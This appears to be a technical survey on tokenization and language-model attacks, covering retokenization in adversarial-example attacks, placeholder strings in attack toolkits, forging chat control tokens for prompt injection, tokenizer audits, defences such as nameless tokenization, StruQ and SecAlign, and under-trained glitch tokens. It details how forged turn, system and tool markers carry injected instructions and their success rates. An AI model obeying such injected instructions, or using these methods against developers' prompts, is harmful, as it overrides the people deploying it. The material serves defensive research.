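Decoding the tokens in the first row to text and tokenizing that text again gives the same tokens. In the second row, the tokenizer takes the longest match, "low", so the model never receives "lo" and "##west". The attack may still work, but only if "low" and "##est" also mislead the model. The tokens in the third row cause an error, but they decode to the original text, which the model still handles correctly. BPE has the same problem. If the tokenizer has learned to merge "lo" and "w", no text will give the model those two tokens in sequence.

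Write z for the chosen tokens, d for the program that turns tokens into text, t for the tokenizer, f for the model and y for the correct answer. The attack misleads the system if

f(t(d(z))) ≠ y.

The new tokens t(d(z)) don't have to equal z, because requiring that would reject attacks that work. The text d(z) must also keep the same correct answer for human readers, as with any other adversarial example.

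Unless an attacker can submit token IDs directly, it matters whether any text produces those tokens. A model can treat the same word very differently when it is split into unfamiliar tokens, as OLMo2 did when " world" was split into " wor" and "ld". A search that allows such splits may find errors that no user could cause by entering text.

### How often the error survives

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues calculated all of GBDA's accuracy figures after retokenization, including BERT's fall from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 84.6% to 10.2% or less on the main MNLI test. In one of their examples, the attack chose "jui" and "cy", which the tokenizer turned into "juic" and "y". They reported a "token error rate" of about 2% and found that the retokenized texts still misled the model.

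A rate of 2% per token can still affect many texts. If each token had an independent 2% chance of changing, about 45% of 30-token texts would contain at least one change. The true share is probably lower, because a new split usually changes neighbouring tokens together. GBDA's penalty for unnatural text probably helps keep the rate low. The attack calculates this penalty using a language model with the same tokenizer, and such a model should assign low probability to wrongly split words.

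They suggest drawing new samples until one is unchanged by the round trip. Testing the text would be simpler and would not reject working attacks. As they describe the procedure, sampling stops when the model misclassifies the chosen tokens. If the text then fails to mislead the model, the attack counts as a failure, even though another draw might have succeeded. Any bias from this would make GBDA look weaker than it is.

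Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that the errors don't depend on an impossible split. They ran the search on GPT-2 and sent the resulting texts to BERT, whose tokenizer splits text by different rules. With up to 1,000 draws per text, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% on AG News and to 10.8% or less on the main MNLI test. BERT never received GPT-2's tokens, so these errors must come from the text.

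An attack can survive retokenization and still be invalid for other reasons. In one of the MNLI examples, GBDA changes "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide concentration. The premise mentions criteria values "where available", so it is reasonable for the model's answer to change from "contradicts" to "implies".

Retokenization changes far more of the tokens in CWBA, an attack that misspells words by replacing their pieces. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, faced the difficulty that a correctly spelled word is often a single token, which leaves no pieces to replace. "Boston" is one token, for example, but the misspelling "bosfon" is "bo", "##sf", "##on". Their attack therefore splits the word in advance, in the hope that the misspelling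 will split in the same places:

1. Use the gradient to find the words that matter most to the prediction.
2. Split each of these words into a start piece, an end piece and at least one piece between them, making the start and end as long as possible.
3. Search for new middle pieces that mislead the model, with penalties for pieces that look different or have a different length.
4. Join the pieces and test the resulting text.

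The tokenizer is less likely to combine the new letters with the start and end pieces if those pieces are long, because a long piece with an extra letter is unlikely to match another vocabulary entry. The vocabulary contains all 26 possible one-letter continuation pieces and 438 of the 676 two-letter ones, but only 1,438 of the 17,576 three-letter ones and 1,573 of the 456,976 four-letter ones.

The precaution works only in part. In one case, the attack chose "bo", "##sl" and "##on", but the tokenizer split "boslon" into "bos" and "##lon". Overall, the tokenizer split 31.2% of the altered words into different pieces from those the attack chose, yet only 3% of attacks failed as a result. Liu and colleagues attribute 35% of all failures to retokenization and the other 65% to searches that hadn't found good enough pieces. The 3% and 35% figures are compatible if about 8.6% of attacks failed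 in total. On the BERT tasks in the paper, failure rates range from about 3% on AG News to 14% on SNIPS, a word-labelling task.

The loss is probably small because either split removes the token "boston". The model has to process unfamiliar fragments in both cases, and it doesn't seem to matter much which ones. If a first attempt fails after retokenization, the attack can also try again with more words, up to 15 per text in sentence classification.

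Liu and colleagues still call retokenization the method's major limitation, because it makes the result harder to control. None of their tasks comes from GLUE, SNLI or SQuAD. The misspellings are also heavy, with about 17 character edits per text on AG News, where human judges' accuracy fell from 90.3% to 80.8%. That drop is a larger problem for the attack's validity than the 3% lost to retokenization.

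### Placeholders during the search

GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. In *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added both operations using a new token, [BLK]. While fine-tuning BERT, they inserted [BLK] at random places in the training texts without changing the correct answers, so the model learned to treat it as a blank.

To insert a token, the attack tries [BLK] at each position and uses the gradient there to choose a token from the vocabulary to replace it. To delete a token, the attack uses the gradient to compare each token in the text with [BLK] and removes the one that seems most important. The final text therefore doesn't contain [BLK], so a user would not have to type it and the model would not receive it.

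The [BLK] attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 4.8% on SNLI and from 85.1% to 5.3% on MNLI. HotFlip, an older gradient-based attack that mainly replaces tokens, reduced it to 6.3% and 8.0%. BERT-ATTACK reduced accuracy to 11.8% on SNLI, but that result is less directly comparable because Guo, Zhang and colleagues copied it from the BERT-ATTACK paper, and their own BERT had extra training with [BLK].

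The attack works on WordPiece tokens, and the paper reports no retokenization check. Deleting a piece can leave a sequence that no text produces. If an attack deletes "low" from "the", "low", "##est", the remaining pieces form "theest", which the tokenizer may split differently. Most of the errors would probably survive retokenization, as they did for GBDA and CWBA, but the 4.8% on SNLI may partly reflect such sequences. Changed meanings are again a larger known problem, since human judges gave only 77% of the altered MNLI examples the same label as the original.

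Other attacks use the unknown token as a placeholder. *Extend Adversarial Policy Against Neural Machine Translation via Unknown Token* (Zou, Huang and Chen, 2025) extends an attack in which a program learns by trial and error which tokens to replace. The older version mostly chose replacements with similar embeddings. Misspellings didn't fit this scheme, because there are too many to list and each can change how the tokenizer splits the word.

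They solved this by offering the unknown token as a possible replacement for every word. If the program selects it, a second procedure replaces it with a misspelling of the original word, for instance by swapping two letters or repeating one, until the result is no longer in the vocabulary. The program then splits the altered text again before sending it to the translation system, so the attack meets the condition for a text attack.

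Zou and colleagues stress that the unknown token stands for rare strings here, not for text that the tokenizer can't represent. In 11 of 12 combinations of language direction and system, the new attack reduced translation quality more than the older version. It lowered one English–German system's quality score of 71 by 52 points, while the older version lowered it by 30. These results concern translation, so they aren't direct evidence about scores on GLUE, SNLI or SQuAD.

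### The string "[UNK]" in attack software

Placeholders can also affect attacks on whole words when those attacks rank the words. The BERT-ATTACK paper uses [MASK] as the placeholder. The version in OpenAttack, an open-source library of attacks, replaces each word in turn with the string "[UNK]" and sends the text to the model under attack. The code uses this string for every model.

That code also never ranks the last word of a text, because its loop ends one word too early, and it can't replace a word that has no rank. In "The acting was dreadful", OpenAttack's version could therefore never change "dreadful", the only word that reveals the sentiment.

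Practice varies even within OpenAttack. Its version of DeepWordBug lets the user set the placeholder, but the default is "UNK" in angle brackets, not BERT's "[UNK]". TextAttack's ranking program also lets the user set the string, with "[UNK]" as the default. Two of its five ranking methods insert the string, and the others delete the word, use the gradient or choose a random order. TextAttack's BERT-ATTACK recipe uses this program, so anyone who runs the recipe on a model other than BERT should check which method and string it passes to the program.

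What the model receives depends on the tokenizer.

| Model | What "[UNK]" becomes |
|---|---|
| BERT, with a tokenizer that protects reserved strings | the unknown token |
| BERT, with Google's reference tokenizer | brackets and letters |
| RoBERTa | most likely brackets and letters |
| GPT-2 | most likely brackets and letters |

Many libraries look for reserved strings before they split the text, which can also let users type control tokens. PaddleNLP, for example, sets one of its WordPiece tokenizers to leave all special tokens whole when splitting text. With such a tokenizer, BERT receives its real unknown token, as the attacker intends.

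According to Hugging Face, RoBERTa's unknown token is `<unk>`, not "[UNK]", and its mask token is `<mask>`. RoBERTa would therefore not recognise "[MASK]" or "[UNK]" as a special token. Lightrun's *huggingface transformers special tokens not tokenized properly*, a bug report on a RoBERTa model, shows how strict the matching can be. The tokenizer kept the mask token whole but did not recognise another bracketed string that the user had expected to be a special token.

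GPT-2's tokenizer first splits text into runs of letters, digits and other symbols. Spice AI's *how to match a string sequence including square brackets using Google RE2* reproduces this rule in a programmer's question about exempting "[UNK]" from it. Without an exemption, the rule separates the brackets from the letters, and BPE tokenizes each part as ordinary text.

### Could the wrong placeholder change a robustness score?

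The texts used for ranking are not the final adversarial examples, so "[UNK]" doesn't remain in the attacked text. Any success that the toolkit reports is still a real error on that text. The placeholder can, however, change the order in which the attack tries the words. If the model reads it as ordinary characters, each word's score combines two effects:

measured importance = effect of losing the word + effect of adding the odd string.

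If the second effect were the same at every position, the order would not change. But the effect probably varies, since a bracketed string may be more disruptive in the middle of a phrase than at the end of a sentence. The following numbers are invented.

| Word | Fall in confidence from losing the word | Further fall from the odd string | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
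| slow | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The attack would now start with "slow" instead of "dull". Ranking the words would still take one query per word, but the attack might then need more queries and change more words before the model makes a mistake. If the number of changes is limited, needing more of them can make the attack fail. OpenAttack's BERT-ATTACK, for example, stops once it has changed more than a fifth of the words. A poor ranking would therefore tend to make a model look more robust than it is, though the wrong order could work better in individual cases.

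CWBA's results indicate how much the choice of words can matter. When Liu and colleagues chose the words at random instead of by gradient, BERT's accuracy after the attack on AG News rose from 3.2% to 54.2%, and the average number of queries from 6.1 to 13.4. A ranking made with the wrong placeholder still contains most of the right information, so the wrong placeholder should have a much smaller effect than random choice. It could still distort a comparison between BERT and RoBERTa if the attack used a real unknown token for one and a string of brackets and letters for the other.

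No published work appears to measure this effect on search order, query count or success rate. A tester could do so fairly easily with TextAttack by attacking the same RoBERTa model three times under the same limits, ranking words first by replacing them with "[UNK]", then by replacing them with RoBERTa's own unknown token, and then by deleting them. Deletion avoids the mismatch because it adds no string to the text.

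## Can a user write the tokens that mark roles and turns?

Users of most open chat models can write the tokens that mark roles and turns. If a user types the text of a control token, the tokenizer usually converts it to the real token unless the developer has prevented this. Attack toolkits that insert "[UNK]" rely on the same conversion, but control tokens matter more because they mark who wrote each part of a conversation.

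### From messages to one sequence

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like other language models, continue a single sequence of tokens. A conversation has several messages from different sources, so a program called the chat template has to join them into one. Developers publish this template with the model.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every message has a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, and the user and assistant roles are for the two sides of the conversation. Many templates also have a role for tool results, such as those from a web search. For each message, a typical template writes a marker that opens a turn, the name of the role, the text, and a marker that closes the turn. After the last message, it opens a turn for the assistant, which the model completes.

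The chat template produces a single string containing both its own markers and the user's text. The tokenizer searches it for reserved entries before splitting the rest, and nothing in the string shows which markers came from the template and which were already in a message.

Suppose a tokenizer assigns the ID 902 to the marker that closes a turn, and a shop uses a model with this tokenizer to summarise reviews. One reviewer types the characters of that marker into a review.

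| Who wrote the marker | ID with the usual lookup | IDs if the tokenizer treats messages as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| The template | 902 | 902 |
| The reviewer | 902 | 12, 55, 310, 12 |

With the usual lookup, the model receives the same ID in both cases, so the review seems to end early. If the reviewer also types the marker that opens a turn and the name of the system role, the rest of the review seems to come from the shop. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model should treat as data. The attacker doesn't have to be the user, because a program may retrieve the text from a web page or a document.

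### The comparison with SQL injection

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the resulting vulnerabilities as "equivalent to SQL injection attacks" (reported in Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). SQL is a language for database commands. In an SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a command, and the visitor types characters that end the text and begin a new command.

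*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of fault to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voice. Callers could get free calls by playing that tone into the handset, for example with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies fixed this by separating signals from speech. Database programmers similarly use prepared statements, which send the command and the user's text separately.

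Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting, `split_special_tokens`, that partly separates the two for language models. When it is on, the tokenizer splits special tokens like any other text. Willison shows this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, where the marker for the assistant's turn becomes six ordinary tokens instead of one reserved ID. The setting has existed since August 2023 but is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

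The setting must apply only to messages, because the template's own markers have to keep their reserved IDs. Willison expected the library's function for applying chat templates to handle this, but wanted confirmation. An audit published two years later found that the function usually doesn't.

### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running extra code from the developer. For the other 256, they passed test conversations through each model's template to find which control tokens it uses, then checked whether text in a user message could produce any of them.

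In all 256 cases, a user could write the tokens that mark roles and turns. This also worked through the library's function for applying chat templates in 99.6% of cases. With `split_special_tokens` on, a user could still forge the tokens in 56.6% of cases.

The setting affects only tokens that a model's files flag as special, and 56.2% of the models have at least one control token without that flag. The unflagged tokens are most often the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. For example, the template of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B uses eight control tokens, six of which lack the flag. Often the setting protects the markers for ordinary turns but not those for tools, so the 56.6% doesn't mean that users can still forge every kind of marker.

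Results varied greatly by developer. With the setting on, 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers were still forgeable, but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI were. Many models on the hub are modified copies of others, so one developer's choice can count dozens of times.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by also counting distinct tokenizer configurations. The 400 most downloaded chat models used 67 configurations, and in 33 of those configurations, about half, the setting missed tool markers. These 33 were used by 255 of the 400 models, so the gap is more common among models than among configurations.

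Both audits cover models that people can download and run. A company that serves a model over the internet can reject messages that contain reserved strings, and an outsider can't see how its tokenizer treats those strings.

### How nameless tokenization works

Yang and colleagues propose a tokenizer in which control tokens have IDs but no names, meaning no string that the tokenizer would convert into them. It builds a prompt as follows:

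1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table of reserved strings. Also remove the step that automatically adds markers at the beginning or end of a text. The copy splits ordinary text exactly as before.
2. Run the chat template with a placeholder instead of each message. Any reserved string in the output must then have come from the template.
3. Cut the output at those reserved strings and replace each one with its ID.
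4. Put the messages back in place of the placeholders. Give each stretch of text between two control tokens to the copied tokenizer as a single piece.

Step 4 keeps the role name and the message together when they are in the same stretch. If the program tokenized them separately, the tokenizer could not merge characters across the boundary, and even harmless prompts might be tokenized differently. In Yang and colleagues' tests, every prompt without an attack had the same tokens as with the standard method.

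The formal condition is short. Let C be the set of reserved IDs that the template uses, t any text that an attacker might write, and E(t) the set of IDs that the tokenizer produces from t. Forgery is impossible if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

A standard tokenizer breaks this condition when t is the string of a control token. The copied tokenizer satisfies it without a list of dangerous strings, provided that the emptied table was the only way to reach the reserved IDs. Yang and colleagues also tried 16,415 variations on control strings, with changed capitals, extra spaces, invisible characters and other Unicode forms. The standard tokenizers turned 27.3% of these into reserved IDs, compared with 5.1% when `split_special_tokens` was on and none with nameless tokenization.

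The proviso matters for at least one model. Zhan and colleagues built a similar tokenizer and found that five tool markers in Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are part of the ordinary vocabulary. Emptying the table doesn't remove them, since ordinary merges might still produce them. For such models, they look for the shortest split of the text that avoids those five tokens. Such a split always exists because a byte-level vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes.

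### Does the ID or the appearance do the damage?

A forged marker could mislead a model because of its reserved ID or because it looks like the start of a new turn. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects with 296 prompts: 100 sentences for sentiment classification, 100 sentence pairs for entailment, and 96 questions with passages from SQuAD. A system message stated the task. The attacker added an instruction at the end of the text to be classified or searched, telling the model to ignore the task and output a particular string.

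Success here means this string appeared in the model's reply. The success rate counts every prompt, unlike the attack success rate for adversarial examples. An injection also doesn't test whether the model understands the review or the passage, because it gives the model something else to do.

The injected instruction was the same in every attack, and only the text that introduced it changed:

- The plain attack added no delimiter.
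- The look-alike attack closed the user's turn, added a one-word reply from the assistant and opened a new user turn, but with misspelled markers that produced no reserved IDs.
- The forged-turn attack did the same with the real markers.
- The forged-system and forged-tool attacks put the instruction in a system message or a tool result.

The table gives average success over five models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The average for the forged-tool attack covers only the two models whose templates have a tool role.

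| Attack | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Look-alike | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Neutralising the real markers reduces the forged turn's success by only 7.1 points. Adding the neutralised markers to a plain injection raises success by 30.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the token ID matters little when the system message only states the task. The look-alike marker's 93.0% success rate supports this conclusion, since it shows that models will treat even a misspelled marker as a boundary between turns.

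The 30.4 points probably reflect the words around the markers as well as the markers' appearance. The forged turn contains the names of the roles and a fake assistant reply suggesting that the original task is finished. When a filter deleted the markers but left those words, the attack still succeeded 74.6% of the time, about 12 points more than the plain injection.

The 7.1 points for the ID may also be an underestimate, because with neutralised markers the attack already succeeded at least 98% of the time on four of the five models, which left almost no room for improvement. On the fifth, Ministral, the real IDs raised success from 67.2% to 100%. But a second injected instruction, worded as a request for a verification code, succeeded on Ministral 67.6% of the time with neutralised markers and 66.2% with real ones, so the ID made almost no difference despite ample room for improvement.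 Averaged over all five models, the real IDs lowered this instruction's success from 92.0% to 90.8%.

### A test where the ID matters more

Zhan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when the attacker's goal was harder. In their test, the model reads a tool result that contains a forged block with an instruction to call another tool the attacker chose. They kept the text of the prompts identical and encoded the markers either as their reserved IDs or as ordinary tokens.

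Splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, which could affect the model by itself. In a control condition, Zhan and colleagues therefore kept the reserved IDs and added the same number of tokens by splitting ordinary words in unusual places. The value of the ID is then

success with reserved IDs and extra tokens − success with split markers.

The table gives results for 400 cases in which the attacker wants the model to take a harmful action. The last column gives results for the same injection with role names in plain words instead of markers.

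| Model | Reserved IDs | Reserved IDs, extra tokens | Split markers | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

The extra tokens make hardly any difference. The reserved IDs add about 60 points on three of the models and 8 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama, which Yang and colleagues also tested, they add 58 points here and 0.3 in the test with the plain task instruction. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the setup. Llama already followed almost every neutralised forged turn in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but it followed far fewer split markers when the attacker wanted a tool call.

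Qwen3-8B seems to recognise the forged turn from its text. The model normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, the attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with split markers but rose slightly with reserved IDs. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker also lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points on this model, but by no more than 10 on the others.

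They attribute the strength of the ID to chat training, where a reserved marker appears only at the beginning or end of a turn, so its embedding can become a signal that new instructions may follow. Ordinary tokens appear in all sorts of text, so a model that receives the marker as several ordinary tokens has to infer from context that the turn has changed.

To test this, they changed only the embedding at each marker's position. On Llama, the average embedding of the marker's ordinary pieces gave a 58.4% success rate, but the embedding of the most similar ordinary token gave 98.4%, as much as the real marker. On Qwen3-8B, neither embedding did better than the split marker.

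This result also points to a limit of any defence that only removes reserved IDs. When Zhan and colleagues let an attacker search for other ways to write the markers, the best substitutes succeeded 70% to 92% of the time against models with such a defence. On three of the four models, these substitutes used ordinary tokens with embeddings close to those of the reserved ones. The defence blocks every reserved ID, but a determined attacker can regain most of the success it removes.

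### Forged tool results and defensive instructions

Yang and colleagues' results show two situations in which the ID matters more. One is the forged tool result, whose average success rate across two models fell from 33.1% to 7.4% with nameless tokenization. They suggest that nothing leads a model to treat a supposed tool result as genuine unless reserved tokens mark it as one. On Qwen, success fell from 66.2% to 14.5%, but the attack had never worked on Ministral, so the finding rests on one model. Zhan and colleagues provide some support. In their test, blocks made only of tool markers succeeded 9 to 20 points more often with reserved IDs on every model that had such markers.

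In the other situation, the developer adds a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | Plain attack | Forged turn | Forged turn, nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

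On Llama and Ministral, the sentence stops nearly all plain attacks but hardly any forged turns. This makes sense because the sentence covers only the user's message, and a successful forgery makes the instruction look like a separate message. Removing the reserved IDs puts the instruction back inside the message that the model should treat as data. This helps a lot on both models, though half of the attacks on Llama still succeed.

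The other models gain little. Gemma resists most of the attacks anyway, and GPT-OSS follows the injected instruction almost every time, with or without a forged turn. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee helps least when nothing else defends the prompt. The GPT-OSS results suggest that it also helps little when the other defence fails.

### When the defence helps the attacker

Nameless tokenization raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, but the effect again varied widely by model. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama, from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma and from 0.0% to 27.0% on Ministral. It fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen and barely changed on GPT-OSS.

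Yang and colleagues point out that the text of the forged message remains in the user's turn after the defence removes its control-token IDs. The order of the turns may explain why this helps the attacker. The forged block closes the user's turn, puts the instruction in a system turn, closes that, and opens an empty user turn. With real control tokens, the instruction is in an earlier, finished turn, and the model has to respond to an empty message. Without them, all the text is part of the user's current message, and the instruction is the last request in it.

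This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhan and colleagues' forged blocks also put the instruction in a system turn and then open a user turn, but removing the reserved IDs reduced their success on Llama from 98.2% to 39.7%. Their blocks were in a tool result instead of a user message, and the instruction was to make a tool call instead of to output a string. No experiment has shown which of these differences reverses the effect.

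A tester who tried only forged system messages could therefore conclude that a sound tokenizer had made Llama less safe. A sound tokenizer guarantees only which token IDs can reach the model, and whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the model interprets the remaining text.

### What filtering and escaping cost

A program can also filter the text before it reaches the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues tried three filters. One deletes control strings, one replaces them with a placeholder, and one escapes them by replacing their characters with full-width homoglyphs, which are wider versions of the same characters. The tokenizer doesn't recognise the escaped version as a reserved string, but a reader still can.

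To measure how filtering affects legitimate text, they wrote 200 questions about blocks of text containing the model's own control strings. The model had to copy a block, name its first control string, count the control strings or replace each one with another word. A programmer who asks a model for help with a chat log might need any of these.

| Treatment | Forged turn | Forged system message | Forged tool result | Correct answers about control strings |
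|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Placeholder | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

Even with no filter, the models answered only 8.5% of the questions correctly, partly because a model that copies a control string may produce the real control token and end its own reply. Nameless tokenization avoids this and did far better overall, though replacing the strings with a placeholder worked better on the task that asked the model to make that replacement.

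Deleting the strings stops more forged turns than nameless tokenization does, because it removes the markers' text as well as their IDs. On Ministral, with the defensive sentence, deletion reduced the forged turn's success rate from 99.0% to 0.7%, compared with 23.3% for nameless tokenization. Deletion does little harm in an application that never needs to discuss control strings, but it would do more in an assistant for programmers. The 200 questions were artificial, so they don't show how often users send such text.

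None of the treatments noticeably changed accuracy on the original tasks. Without an attack, it averaged between 88.6% and 89.1% in every condition, and Yang and colleagues attribute the small differences to random variation in GPT-OSS's output.

### Training the model to separate instructions from data

Filtering and tokenizer changes can't stop an attacker who simply writes a persuasive instruction. StruQ therefore combines a filter with training. It works as follows:

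1. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately.
2. A program deletes StruQ's reserved delimiters from the data and repeats this until nothing changes. One pass isn't enough, because a deletion can create a new match: removing "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".
3. The program joins the two parts with reserved delimiters.
4. The model is one that Chen and colleagues have trained on examples in this format. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the data wherever an example had any data, and the correct response ignores that instruction.

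Chen and colleagues tested the StruQ defense on two 2023 models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. StruQ cut the success rate of the strongest handwritten attack, which used the real delimiters and a fake reply, from 96% to 0% on both models. Delimiters with small changes, such as different capitals or a typo, succeeded 61% to 93% of the time on undefended models and at most 1% with StruQ. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find harmful strings, still succeeded against StruQ on 58% of examples with Llama and 56% with Mistral.

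StruQ had little effect on the quality of the models' responses, but its filter deletes every pair of hash signs, which would damage Markdown headings. The method also requires the developer to specify which text is instruction and which is data. This is easy for a program that summarises reviews but awkward for an open-ended chat, where one message may contain both.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training shows the model a good response but never a bad one. A language model has so many possible outputs that making one more likely does little to rule out another. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses to the same input x: a good response g, which follows the developer's instruction, and a bad response b, which follows the injected one. It minimises

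loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(g|x) ÷ π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x) ÷ π₀(b|x))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability before this training, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. The comparison with π₀ discourages the model from changing more than it needs to.

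The strongest attack succeeded on 89% of examples against the chat version of Mistral 7B and 97% against that of Llama 3 8B. StruQ reduced these figures to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. The training takes only two hours on four graphics processors for a model with seven billion parameters. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by two to three points and hardly lowered them on most other tests.

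Chen and colleagues warn that SecAlign may fail against attacks they did not test. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later described attacks that break defences of this kind.

A defence can also reduce performance on ordinary tasks more than SecAlign did. Yang and colleagues tested a model with ASIDE, a method that represents instructions and data differently inside the model. ASIDE stopped nearly every attack, but the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 11.4 points lower than that of a comparable model without it. In a model with ISE, a milder method that adds a learned label to each part of the input, nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. Adding a tokenizer defence to a trained one can therefore make attacks less or more successful, so a developer would have to test the combination.

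### Crashed servers

A forged token can also affect the software that runs the model. *Token Injection* (Ding and Xu, 2025), presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference, reported that special tokens in an ordinary text message could crash several widely used inference servers, the programs that pass users' requests to a model. These programs treat some special tokens as information about a request's structure, and they can fail if the rest of the request doesn't match. One server often handles many users, so a crash can interrupt service for all of them.

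Ding and Xu also searched for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none, though they tested the servers only from the outside. By the time of the talk, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source server, had fixed the problems Ding and Xu reported. The developers of four other servers had not responded.

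## What happens when a token is in the vocabulary but was hardly trained?

A model often can't repeat a token that rarely appeared in its training data, let alone answer a question about it. The tokenizer still converts the text to a valid token ID. But training has barely changed that token's embedding, except perhaps to shrink it towards zero, and the rest of the model hasn't learned to interpret it.

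An under-trained token keeps its own ID, unlike a word that becomes [UNK], but the model has learned nothing reliable about what that ID means. A correctly typed string can produce such a token, so nobody has to alter the text.

Counting unknown tokens therefore doesn't reveal the problem. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) describes a related case involving TinyLlama, a small model that uses byte fallback. On text in Odia, an Indian language, its tokenizer produces no unknown tokens, but 93.6% of its tokens carry no word meaning.

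### Built on one text, trained on another

Such tokens arise mainly when developers build the vocabulary from one body of text, usually a smaller one, and train the model on another.

The problem became widely known in 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote on the forum LessWrong about " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Researchers now often call tokens like it glitch tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues report in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) that when they asked text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, to repeat the string, it answered "Distribute", though their table omits a letter from the string.

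Some of the models tested in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) share a vocabulary, so the paper provides good evidence that the mismatch between the two texts is the cause. The table shows how many of each model's most suspicious tokens failed a repetition test.

| Model | Vocabulary | Model's training text | Tokens that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | closer to the vocabulary's text | 67 of 999 |
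| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | further from it | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX's | the same dataset | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | a different dataset | 178 of 993 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is under-trained therefore depends on the model as well as the vocabulary.

A single document can create such a token, because BPE counts every repetition of a pair, even if all of them come from one file. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, to one document that repeats the same filler string. They traced several Swiss German words to a file of solutions to a word game.

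### Finding under-trained tokens from the embeddings

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, so Land and Bartolo look for signs of undertraining in the model itself. Besides input embeddings, a model has output embeddings, which it uses to score each token as a possible next token. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output.

If a token never appears in the training data, its row in the input table changes only through weight decay, which many developers use to shrink all the values slightly at each step, so the row ends up close to zero. In the output table, every training step changes every row, and the rows of tokens that are never the right answer all move in much the same direction, away from the model's average output vector.

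This gives two indicators for a token i:

length(i) = ‖e_in(i)‖

distance(i) = 1 − (e_out(i) · u) ÷ (‖e_out(i)‖ × ‖u‖),

where e_in and e_out are its input and output embeddings, and u is the average output embedding of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders. A low value of either indicator is suspicious. Suppose two unused tokens have output embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 1), so that u is (2, 2). A token at (1, 1) points the same way and has a distance of 0, while one at (2, −2) has a distance of 1.

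Land and Bartolo use the length for models with separate tables and the distance for the others. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Remove tokens that no text produces, which retokenization reveals, and tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by the indicator and take the most suspicious 2%.
3. Give the model three prompts that repeat the token so often that it is the obvious continuation.
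4. Confirm the token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

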